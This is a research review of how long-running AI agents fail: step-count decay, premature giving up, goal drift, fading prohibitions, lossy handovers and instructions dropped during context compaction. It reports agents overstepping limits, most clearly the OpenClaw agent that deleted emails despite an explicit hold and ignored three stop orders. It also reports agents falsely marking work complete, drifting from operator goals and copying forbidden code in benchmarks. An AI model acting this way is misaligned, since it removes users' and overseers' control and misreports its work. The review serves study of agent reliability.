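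Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents' success depends on the number of steps and not on the length of the text. Mittal tested nine models, mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In one task, the models had to keep track of several account balances. They received the same operations either one at a time, with the full history or a shortened one, or all together in a single prompt. Mittal reports that each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened one and 33% with the single prompt.

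Shortening the history didn't help, but that doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the shortened version also removed some of the model's earlier working, which it may have needed. The result is still a good reason not to cut text indiscriminately.

### Agents that give up too early

Shortening the history did help in a more realistic task. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four recent open models on hard questions that required many searches. The models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt, long before they had filled their context windows of about 200,000 tokens or more. The table shows GLM-4.7's results on a set of web research questions, with its full history and with a summary replacing the history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens.

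| | Full history | Regular summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Gave up, or gave a wrong answer with doubts | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| Reached a limit without answering | 0% | 41.6% |
| Average number of tool calls | 27.7 | 62.8 |

Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could partly explain why agents give up more often in long runs. Xia and colleagues therefore compared runs of similar length, and found that agents generally gave up more often when more of their steps had got nowhere. Telling the agent to continue reduced giving up only from 58.2% to 57.8%, so the earlier failed steps seem to matter more than a lack of encouragement.

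With summaries, however, the agent also searched more than twice as much, which probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. It may not have reasoned any better at each step.

Xia's and Mittal's results may differ because the old text held different kinds of information. A search agent can usually do without the details of a failed search, but a bookkeeping agent needs the balances. A plant's history contains both kinds, and during a quiet hour it may not be obvious which old readings will matter later.

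*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an even larger decline in web agents. Their success rate fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to under 10% when the same task was placed in a long history, even though the information they needed was still in their context window. Most lost track of the objective and repeated the same unproductive actions.

### Drift from an assigned goal

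An agent can also work competently towards the wrong objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as maximising profit. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for a competing goal, such as reducing emissions, but no orders to change its goal.

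All four models drifted to some extent, and drifted more as they became more likely to copy patterns already in their context. They drifted much less when the prompt stated firmly that the assigned goal was the only one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

Models from later in 2025 resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found that every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Thinking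 therefore helps a model less when its history contains bad investments than when it contains wrong sums, as in Sinha and colleagues' study.

A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. An operator who changes an agent's instructions during a long run can't assume the new ones will take effect.

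The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients by priority, most models recovered well from an inherited history of bad decisions. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because the task was simpler.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in long conversations and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. Suppose that, each turn, an agent corrects a quarter of its existing drift but adds 0.05 to its drift score. The score then settles at 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, and gets about 94% of the way there in 10 turns. Ending the episode after 100 turns would do little good, because the agent would already have spent 90 of them close to its maximum drift. Reminders or much shorter episodes would help more.

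### Prohibitions that fade while still in view

An agent may also stop obeying a standing restriction that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with 12 models in a scripted software-debugging session. At the second turn, the model read a file of eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report, which Gamage's software checked against the rules.

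Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for four of the models. The table shows the percentage of reports that complied with each of five rules at turns 5 and 25, with 30 trials in each case.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with a set tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
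| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Never use the word "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

In Gamage's best-known result, Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. The whole session used at most about 35,000 tokens, so the rule was still in the model's context window.

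The paper concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, which is too broad. Most prohibitions held, Qwen often broke one requirement from the start, and Gemma barely slipped. A more cautious reading is that some models gradually return to a habit, such as using bullet points in reports, that a rule had partly suppressed.

Gamage thinks the growing text draws attention away from the rule, but did not measure attention. To test this, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of extra software tools. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 was 50% with the descriptions and 73% without them, but with 30 trials that difference could be chance. Neutral filler of similar length had 38% of the effect of the realistic descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the amount of text doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

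The agent's own errors may matter at least as much. Once a model has used prohibited bullet points, its history contains an example to copy. Each response that includes an incident number likewise makes the next more likely to include it, but obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying effect from a loss of attention.

A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have thought Mistral was following its instructions perfectly. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every 7 to 10 turns, depending on the model, but reports no test of this.

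We don't know whether more serious prohibitions fade like this. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found no violations in 189 episodes with seven newer models while rules such as a ban on outside email were still in context. However, the only history length Chen gives for this condition is 5,900 tokens. Real jobs can be much longer than either experiment. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem, though the token count is apparently a running total.

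### Watching for rare events

None of these studies tests an AI agent on a task like Mackworth's clock, where the observer only had to report occasional skips of the pointer. Chroma's searches are similar in that the model looks for one sentence among many. But the model receives all the text at once, along with a question about what to find, while an operator has to notice a signal as it arrives.

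Menon and colleagues came a little closer to testing this in an experiment where agents had to pursue a temporary goal until a set threshold had passed. Newer models consistently noticed the change, even after 32 steps. But each run had only one such change, and the agents knew to expect it.

A direct test would send an agent a stream of routine readings with an occasional fault and count its hits and false alarms. Experimenters could then calculate whether the agent became less able to recognise faults or only less willing to report them, as psychologists do with human observers. They should vary the waiting time and the amount of text separately, since we expect only the text to affect the model. Without such results, the vigilance decrement is no basis for setting the length of an AI episode.

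METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would, and it fails half the time. Its horizon is therefore not evidence that it can watch a control panel for 12 hours, a job with no finished product to score.

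### "Context anxiety" and the length of an episode

Developers sometimes restart an agent to prevent a fault that a later model may not have. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, sometimes called "context anxiety". The developers added context resets to the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and passes on its requests to use tools. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer needed.

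Anthropic gives no figures, and it is describing its own products. Its account also covers only one cause of stopping early, an approaching context limit. In Xia and colleagues' study, models stopped early with much of their context windows unused, so the limit probably wasn't the reason.

The shift-length formula from the hospital trials shows how useful restarts can become harmful as models improve. Let b be the rise in an agent's error rate with each additional unit of text, and c the number of errors that each restart adds. The best episode length is then √(2c/b). If a new model cuts b to a quarter, the best length doubles. If b falls to zero, restarts only add errors, so there is no best length.

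Human limits are far more stable, because people need about as much sleep now as they did in Mackworth's time. The right episode length for AI could change from one model to the next, or between tasks such as searching and bookkeeping. Developers who use restarts to protect performance should therefore measure b and c again whenever they change the model or the task. Drexler's argument for bounded tasks suggests limiting episodes for safety, and that reason still applies if performance over long runs improves.

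## AI agents that continue a predecessor's unfinished work

An agent that restarts with an empty context window has to work from whatever the last episode left behind. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

Most human handovers are easier than handovers between AI episodes. A nurse coming on duty usually knows the ward and often the patient, and mainly needs to hear what has changed. A new AI episode starts with extensive general knowledge of programming but no knowledge of the program it is taking over. HSE advises extra care when an operator returns after a long absence, and every AI successor starts in that position.

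### How Anthropic hands over a software project

An outside summary with the same title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists three failures that Anthropic observed. Some agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context partway through, leaving broken code with no explanation. Later agents saw that a lot of work had been done and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end.

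The night operator at Texas City left a half-finished start-up and an ambiguous log, which caused the same trouble as the first group of agents did. The agents that declared the work finished too early made roughly the same mistake as the production supervisor on Piper Alpha, who drew a reasonable conclusion from incomplete paperwork.

Anthropic drew on the habits of human engineers for remedies. An initializer agent first turns the specification into a list of features. Each later agent builds one feature, leaves the program in a working state and writes notes for its successor. HSE similarly asks plant managers to finish critical maintenance within one shift.

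| Anthropic's remedy | What it gives the next agent | Closest human practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Everything the finished program must do, and which parts already work | A start-up procedure with the completed steps ticked off |
| Progress file | An account of what earlier agents did | The shift log |
| Version history | Every saved change to the code, in order | A maintenance log, although nobody can undo a repair by turning back a page |
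| Test at the start of each session | Direct evidence that the program still works | The incoming anaesthetist's own examination of the patient |

The progress file serves the purpose Honeywell gives for refinery shift logs, coordinating work across shifts. The feature list provides a reference that logs often lack. It is written before the work begins, so an agent can check a predecessor's notes against it and notice an omission. On Piper Alpha, the file of suspended permits could have been used this way. None of the four remedies is a read-back, but the opening test can expose some of the errors that a read-back would catch.

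Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that the earlier design improved results, but that agents still tended to go wrong on more complex tasks.

There is little independent evidence about which parts help. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications, and found almost no proper measurements. The exception was a test of one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks, where success ranged from 68% to 88% (17 to 22 tasks). Eight equally good harnesses could easily differ by that much through chance.

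### Eight lives and a 300-character note

To measure what a handover loses, researchers need to know what it should have contained. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, solved this by building 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps but doesn't explain the rules. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts an operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one more move in between. If the agent takes too long, everything stops.

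An agent plays a world in "lives". A life ends when the agent runs out of moves, breaks a fatal rule or reaches the goal, and it earns a score from 0 to 5 marks. The layout changes between lives, so a memorised series of moves is almost useless while the rules remain valid. With no information, a reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives. With a designer's note that stated the rules in at most 300 characters, it succeeded in 95.8%. (Several early versions of these notes stated every rule and still failed until Liu reworded them, so a complete note is not always a usable one.)

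In the main experiment, one agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the relay, eight agents played one life each. Each agent received a 300-character note, played, and wrote a new note from the old one and its own life. The table gives average marks in lives 5 to 8. The last column is

share lost = (full history − relay) / (full history − no information)

| Model | No information | Relay | Full history | Share lost |
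|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

All six models learned less in the relay than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. For the other two, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after two and a half or three lives.

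Liu modelled the experiment on one by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for each other. Those chains learned nearly as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. This human result gives no assurance about AI relays, but it also does not establish that people are better at handovers, because each person had two lives and the next player did not face a new layout.

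### What the relay lost

A relay differs from a single long-lived agent in three ways: the agent changes, somebody compresses the history, and each later note compresses an earlier one. Liu separated these effects with two further relays. In one, every new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, with no note. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the complete record. Comparing neighbouring versions splits the loss into three parts:

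total loss = change of agent + one compression + repeated compression

The next table gives the result, in marks, for the ten worlds where each model lost most.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Changing the agent did not clearly hurt performance. This would be more surprising with people, but here both agents run the same model and read the record in the same way. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better with fresh agents, although the interval only just excludes zero. The fresh agents received the screens and actions of earlier lives but not the reasoning, so they may have been less likely to stick with old guesses, just as a newly arrived anaesthetist can spot something a colleague has been misreading.

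For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing notes from notes. Luck probably explains little of this result, although the ten worlds were chosen for having the worst results, and some may have been included partly because their relays were unlucky. When GPT-6.1 Sol replayed them with different instructions for the 300-character note, it scored 1.57 and 1.98, close to the original 1.65. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of that model's 0.64 lost marks.

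Some simple arithmetic shows how rewriting can do so much damage. Suppose an agent can work out a rule only by comparing three lamp patterns, and each life shows one of them. A single pattern looks meaningless, so suppose each writer keeps it in the note only half the time. The first pattern has to survive two notes and the second has to survive one. The third agent then has all three patterns with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. For a rule that takes k lives to see, where writers keep an unexplained observation with probability q, the chance is

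q^(k(k − 1)/2)

At q = 0.5, this is 50% for two lives and under 2% for four. Real relays do better because patterns recur, but an agent with the full record doesn't depend on luck.

The contents of the notes fit this explanation. In GPT-6.1 Sol's relays, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The agents passed on conclusions well but lost the observations that a successor needed to reach new conclusions.

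### Why middling worlds lose most

An agent that can work out the rules in one life only has to state them in its note. GPT-6.1 Sol lost just 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives. When a world is too hard even for an agent with a full history, there is nothing to hand over. Weaker models learned little in the worlds of dials and lamps under any condition, and lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks there, compared with up to 1.22 in easier worlds.

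The relay does most harm in worlds between these extremes, which a model can only just learn. GPT-6.1 Sol's results don't fully fit this pattern. It lost 0.62 marks on worlds that took it three or four lives to solve and 1.01 on those that took longer or that it never solved, so its loss was still rising in the hardest group. Liu's broader point, that a stronger model still suffers the loss but on harder problems, holds up better.

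On a continuous watch, a bearing might run slightly warmer each night, with no single reading high enough to mention. Each shift could then write an accurate log without anyone noticing the trend.

### How far the result depends on the short note

Three hundred characters is about two sentences, and real agents usually leave much more. Liu therefore tried longer notes on the ten high-loss worlds:

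| Model | 300 characters, from the last note | 1,500 characters, from the last note | 300 characters, from the full record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.10 | 3.97 | 4.18 | 4.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.65 | 3.83 | 3.47 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.56 | 2.31 | 2.37 | 3.59 |

The longer note removed 84% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss, about two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's and over a third of GPT-5.6 Terra's, so the headline figures depend heavily on the note's length. Liu nevertheless argues that the limit is not the real obstacle, because a writer who had seen the full record could do well in 300 characters and gained nothing from having 1,500. Both points are right, because 300 characters are enough to state the rules once somebody knows them, but not enough to record the clues from which a later agent might discover them.

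We can't apply the 1,500-character figure to real work. One life in these worlds probably produces between 1,300 and 6,300 characters of screen text, so a 1,500-character note can preserve a good part of it. An episode that fills a 200,000-token context window contains more than a hundred times as much text.

Better instructions did not help. Liu asked the writers to revise the old note, to mark what they had verified, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but none of these came close to the benefit of reading the record. A heading can't supply a conclusion that nobody has reached. I-PASS headings may work better for doctors because the outgoing doctor usually knows the facts and only needs reminding to pass them on.

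Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's context window and giving it to whoever writes each new summary. This is good advice for a project of limited length. In a watch that never ends, the record eventually grows too long for one writer to read, so the writer would also need tools to search it and plot trends.

### When a different model takes over

In Liu's relays, predecessor and successor were always the same model. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues had one model finish a job that a stronger or weaker one had started. They used 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, which checks each repair by running tests. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol.

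The predecessor's edited files always stayed in place. The successor also received either the entire history, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary by the incoming model, or only the original task and a message that someone had already worked on it. The moment of the switch varied too, and the table averages over seven moments.

| Problems solved (%) | Claude, stronger takes over | GPT, stronger takes over | Claude, weaker takes over | GPT, weaker takes over |
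|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Entire history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by incoming model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

(A model's score alone differs between columns because each comparison includes only problems that the first model had not finished by the switch.)

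A stronger successor did best when it received the files without the weaker model's history. It scored higher than with the entire history, by 3 points for Claude and 12 for GPT, and neither interval includes zero. A weaker successor did about 5 points worse without the stronger model's history. Ganz and colleagues conclude that a strong model's reasoning helps a weaker successor, while a weak model's reasoning hinders a stronger one. Telling Opus 4.7 that a different model had done the earlier work raised its score by only about one point.

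The files may also have done some harm. Even without the history, the stronger models solved fewer problems than they did from a clean start, presumably because they built on bad edits. For the Claude pair, continuing with the entire history cost $1.61 per problem, while abandoning the attempt and starting again with Opus 4.7 cost $0.90 and solved more.

Results were different for other kinds of work. Ganz and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models a switch recovered:

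recovery = (after the switch − weaker alone) / (stronger alone − weaker alone)

| Work, with the entire history passed on | Models | Stronger takes over | Weaker takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Claude | 47% | 50% |
| Repairing software | GPT | 36% | 79% |
| Searching the web | GPT | 96% | 57% |
| Tasks whose requirements arrive in pieces | Claude | 86% | 31% |

On 200 difficult search questions, the stronger model almost fully made up for the weaker model's start. It also needed about three fewer steps than it would have from scratch, so the earlier searches helped somewhat. Search probably differs from coding here because a web page is still good evidence if a weaker model found it, whereas a bad edit changes the program that the successor has to repair. The researchers did not test summarizing or removing the history in the search tasks, so we don't know whether a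 stronger searcher would also benefit from inheriting less of it.

The tasks with staged requirements most resemble a continuous watch. No model could solve them until the last requirement arrived, so the model on duty at the end mattered most. A plant owner might want a cheap model to watch through the quiet hours and call a stronger one when something happens. The search results somewhat support this, but the coding results suggest giving the stronger model direct access to the plant's condition instead of a long account of the cheap model's thoughts about it.

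### Why a repository is easier to hand over than a watch

A code repository stores the state of the work outside the agent. An incoming agent can read every file, run the tests and look up earlier changes, and the code does not change between episodes. Liu describes an experiment by KC and Budathoki in which successors continued interrupted coding tasks from the repository alone, or from the repository plus notes or a full history. The extra material saved the successors work but had a smaller effect on how many problems they solved.

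We can state the ideal case exactly. Let S be everything stored outside the agent, H the rest of its history and A the right next action. The handover loses nothing that matters if

P(A | S, H) = P(A | S)

so that someone who knows S would learn nothing more about what to do from H.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations designed around this idea, which mathematicians call the Markov property. The agent works through a plan on disk that gives each step an objective, an approach and a way to verify the result. It tries the step on a temporary copy of the simulation model and saves the change only if the checks pass. Software then rebuilds the context window for the next step from the stored record, which includes failed attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six test problems. Anthropic's later work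 on managed agents also distinguishes the session from the model's context window.

Even a repository doesn't fully meet the condition, since the weaker models in Ganz and colleagues' study missed the history. A continuous watch is usually much further from meeting it.

Someone taking over a watch can measure the physical part of its state, but one reading may not be enough. In a boy recovering from a burst appendix, a pulse of 110 is reassuring if it has fallen from 130 and worrying if it has risen from 95. A stored chart would show which way the pulse had moved, but it would not include the surgeon's expectations or a temporary ban on food.

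The boy's condition also keeps changing during the handover, and nobody can return him to yesterday evening's state and start again. Unlike someone who takes over a deteriorating patient, a new coding agent can spend an hour reading before it changes anything, and it can always delete bad work left by its predecessor.

Software tests are a good way to store expectations because they state in advance what a result should be and anyone can run them later. Designers of an AI watch could similarly have an outgoing episode record, for example, that a tank should cool below 60 degrees by two o'clock, and have a separate program raise an alarm if it doesn't. I-PASS contingency plans work in much the same way, except that a doctor has to remember to check.

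Someone still has to think of the expectation before it is needed. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with agents' memory, where Claude must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A programmer who forgot to write a test can add one after the program fails and rerun the program, but on a watch the first sign of a missing expectation may be an emergency.

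## How standing restrictions are lost when an agent's history is summarised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, connected an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The agent then "lost my original instruction" and started deleting emails. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and ordering it to stop three times in the next three minutes, while it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

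The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists one news report and gives the cause only as Yue's own diagnosis. Compaction can't fully explain what happened, because she sent the orders to stop after the history had been compacted. Perhaps the agent did not read new messages until it had finished a batch of commands, which would be a separate fault.

### Re-creating the inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could produce this behaviour. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar instruction and an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens). When the agent's context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it using OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued each one five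 times, with a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. Only 25 sessions began from a summary that still contained the restriction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 100 results are not independent, because each summary was used for five sessions, but the difference is large and in the direction Yue's explanation predicts.

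OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but the model still left the restriction out of three-quarters of the summaries. One summary also changed the job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

### What survives one compaction

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions, such as never sending an email on the user's behalf or always giving measurements in metric units. They inserted each one into the first user message of long records of chat, tool use and online research. The summaries were on average less than 1% as long as the records.

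On average, only 17% of the instructions survived across eight methods in three settings, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other removes individual tokens, and both lost nearly all the instructions. Without them, the average is 23%. The best method, GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt, kept 98% of the instructions in research but only 7% in chat, so a developer can't assume that a summariser that works well for one job will work for another.

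Instructions were more likely to survive compaction the later they appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of instructions in the tool-use records survived when they came in the first message, 57% in the middle, and 80% just before compaction. People tend to state standing restrictions at the start of a job, where the fewest survived. Calling an instruction important raised survival from 24% to 38% in one comparison, and repeating it helped up to a point.

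To see what an agent does after losing a restriction, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a set of tools and requests that tested six of the instructions. For example, a user who had asked for drafts only would now ask the agent to email Sarah.

| What the model had in its context | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| Full history, restriction never stated | 27.8% |
| Full history, restriction in the first message | 73.4% |
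| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the restriction added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if the user had never stated the restriction. But even with the full history, it did not reliably obey the restriction, which fits the earlier evidence that instructions can lose their effect while still in context. The model complied most often when given a short summary followed by a fresh copy of the restriction. Compaction can therefore make an agent more compliant, provided the restriction is kept outside the summary.

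Chen found similar losses with newer models. Each run in that benchmark contains a rule and a later request that would break it. After one compaction, the seven models broke the rule in 30% of runs, though they never broke it while it was in context. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

GLM-5.1 did well because of its summaries. When Chen swapped summaries between models, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summary and 53% with DeepSeek's, though there were only 15 runs in each case. So if a relay uses different models, a careful successor can't make up for a predecessor that leaves rules out of its summary.

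Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of rules against things like revealing a customer's social security number by only 6 points. Because of their training, models usually refuse requests that would break the second kind of rule. A plant's local restrictions belong to the first kind, since no model could learn in training that a particular pump must stay off tonight.

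### Ten compactions in a row

An agent on a long job compacts its history many times, and each new summary draws on the last. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in ProgramBench, a software benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The researchers had a model check each summary for the three rules and compared a sample of its verdicts with a person's.

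The prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93.

These figures do not fit a constant rate of loss. If every compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, the share left after n compactions would be

(2/3)ⁿ

which is under 2% after ten. The table compares this with the results.

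| Compactions | Rules left, as reported | Rules left if a third went each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 67% |
| 10 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 12% | under 0.01% |

About half of the rules that survived the first compaction were still there at the tenth. Over those nine compactions, the average share kept each time was

(0.36 / 0.69)^(1/9) ≈ 0.93

so the first compaction removed about 31% of the rules and each later one about 7% of what remained.

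One possible reason is that the rule is hardest to keep in the first summary, because the writer has to pick it out of a very long history. Once the rule is in a short summary, the next writer is more likely to copy it, just as the agents in Liu's relay usually passed on a correct fact that was already in the note.

Another possibility is that some rules are much more likely to be lost than others from the start, and these tend to disappear first. Suppose that 40% of rules have a 70% chance of disappearing at each compaction and the other 60% have a 5% chance. Then 31% disappear at the first compaction and 36% survive ten, which is almost exactly the reported pattern, even though no rule becomes safer over time.

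The risk of losing a rule seems to depend more on the model than on which rule it is. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The three rules were omitted about equally often, from 77%, 79% and 82% of summaries in the runs where the agent had not cheated before its first compaction. The two GPT models also compacted far more often than Opus, so they probably supplied most of the later summaries. Some of the apparent loss after the first compaction may therefore reflect a change in the mix of models being averaged.

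Even a 7% loss at each compaction is serious for a continuous watch, because compactions continue indefinitely and the number of surviving rules halves every nine or ten of them. Chen also found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Why prohibitions leave no trace

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They used a model to extract 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction happened. The summaries that followed contained 81% of them, a much higher share than on ProgramBench, but the losses were uneven.

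| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a given condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a given part of the program | 36.8% |

A second model, acting as judge, found more losses overall but also rated features the safest kind.

The most likely explanation is that following a request for a feature leaves evidence in the work, while following a prohibition rarely does. An agent that has forgotten the request for a warning can still find the warning in the code and mention it in the summary. But if the user has said not to touch the payments code, an agent that obeys leaves it looking the same as code that nobody has got round to yet. Similarly, a nurse can't tell by looking at a patient that the patient must not eat. Process instructions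 are also hard to recover, because a finished program doesn't show whether the agent paused for review.

A summariser also has little reason to include prohibitions, because it is instructed mainly to include whatever will help the agent continue. Salle and colleagues point out that constraints are needed "only to continue correctly". For example, an agent can delete emails without knowing that it needs permission.

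Agents can leave a record of a restriction by writing it down as they work. Wang and colleagues tested 126 restrictions from real reports of software problems. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of them, because some agents had repeated the restriction while working. In the artificial records, where agents had no reason to mention the restriction, the same method preserved almost none. An agent on watch could write "left pump A off, as instructed" in its log, which would give the next summariser something recent to copy.

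Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect these losses. Salle and colleagues varied the point of compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. Its scores hardly changed, and neither did those of Opus 4.6, because agents recovered most of what they needed from their own files and the score depended on the finished work. On ProgramBench, copied code could even pass the same tests as original code. A developer who chose a compaction method by its scores could easily choose one that discarded every rule.

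### From a missing rule to a broken one

A missing restriction does harm only if something comes up that it would have prevented. Roughly,

risk = chance the restriction is lost × chance an occasion arises × chance the agent then does the forbidden thing

In Chen's benchmark the middle factor is one, because every run ends with a request that the rule forbids. In a set of 81 compacted runs, the agent broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary had dropped it. To check that the rule itself made the difference, Chen hand-edited a summary for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary lacked it and in none after it was restored.

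Agents have fewer occasions to break a dropped restriction in ordinary work. Salle and colleagues followed each ProgramBench rule from one compaction to the next, leaving out runs in which the agent had already cheated. Agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases after a summary had dropped it and 0.3% after a summary had kept it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. They violated none of the six dropped scope exclusions that came up. Opus 4.6 broke ProgramBench's rules in 12 runs, but in 10 of them it did so before any compaction, so summaries can't have caused those violations.

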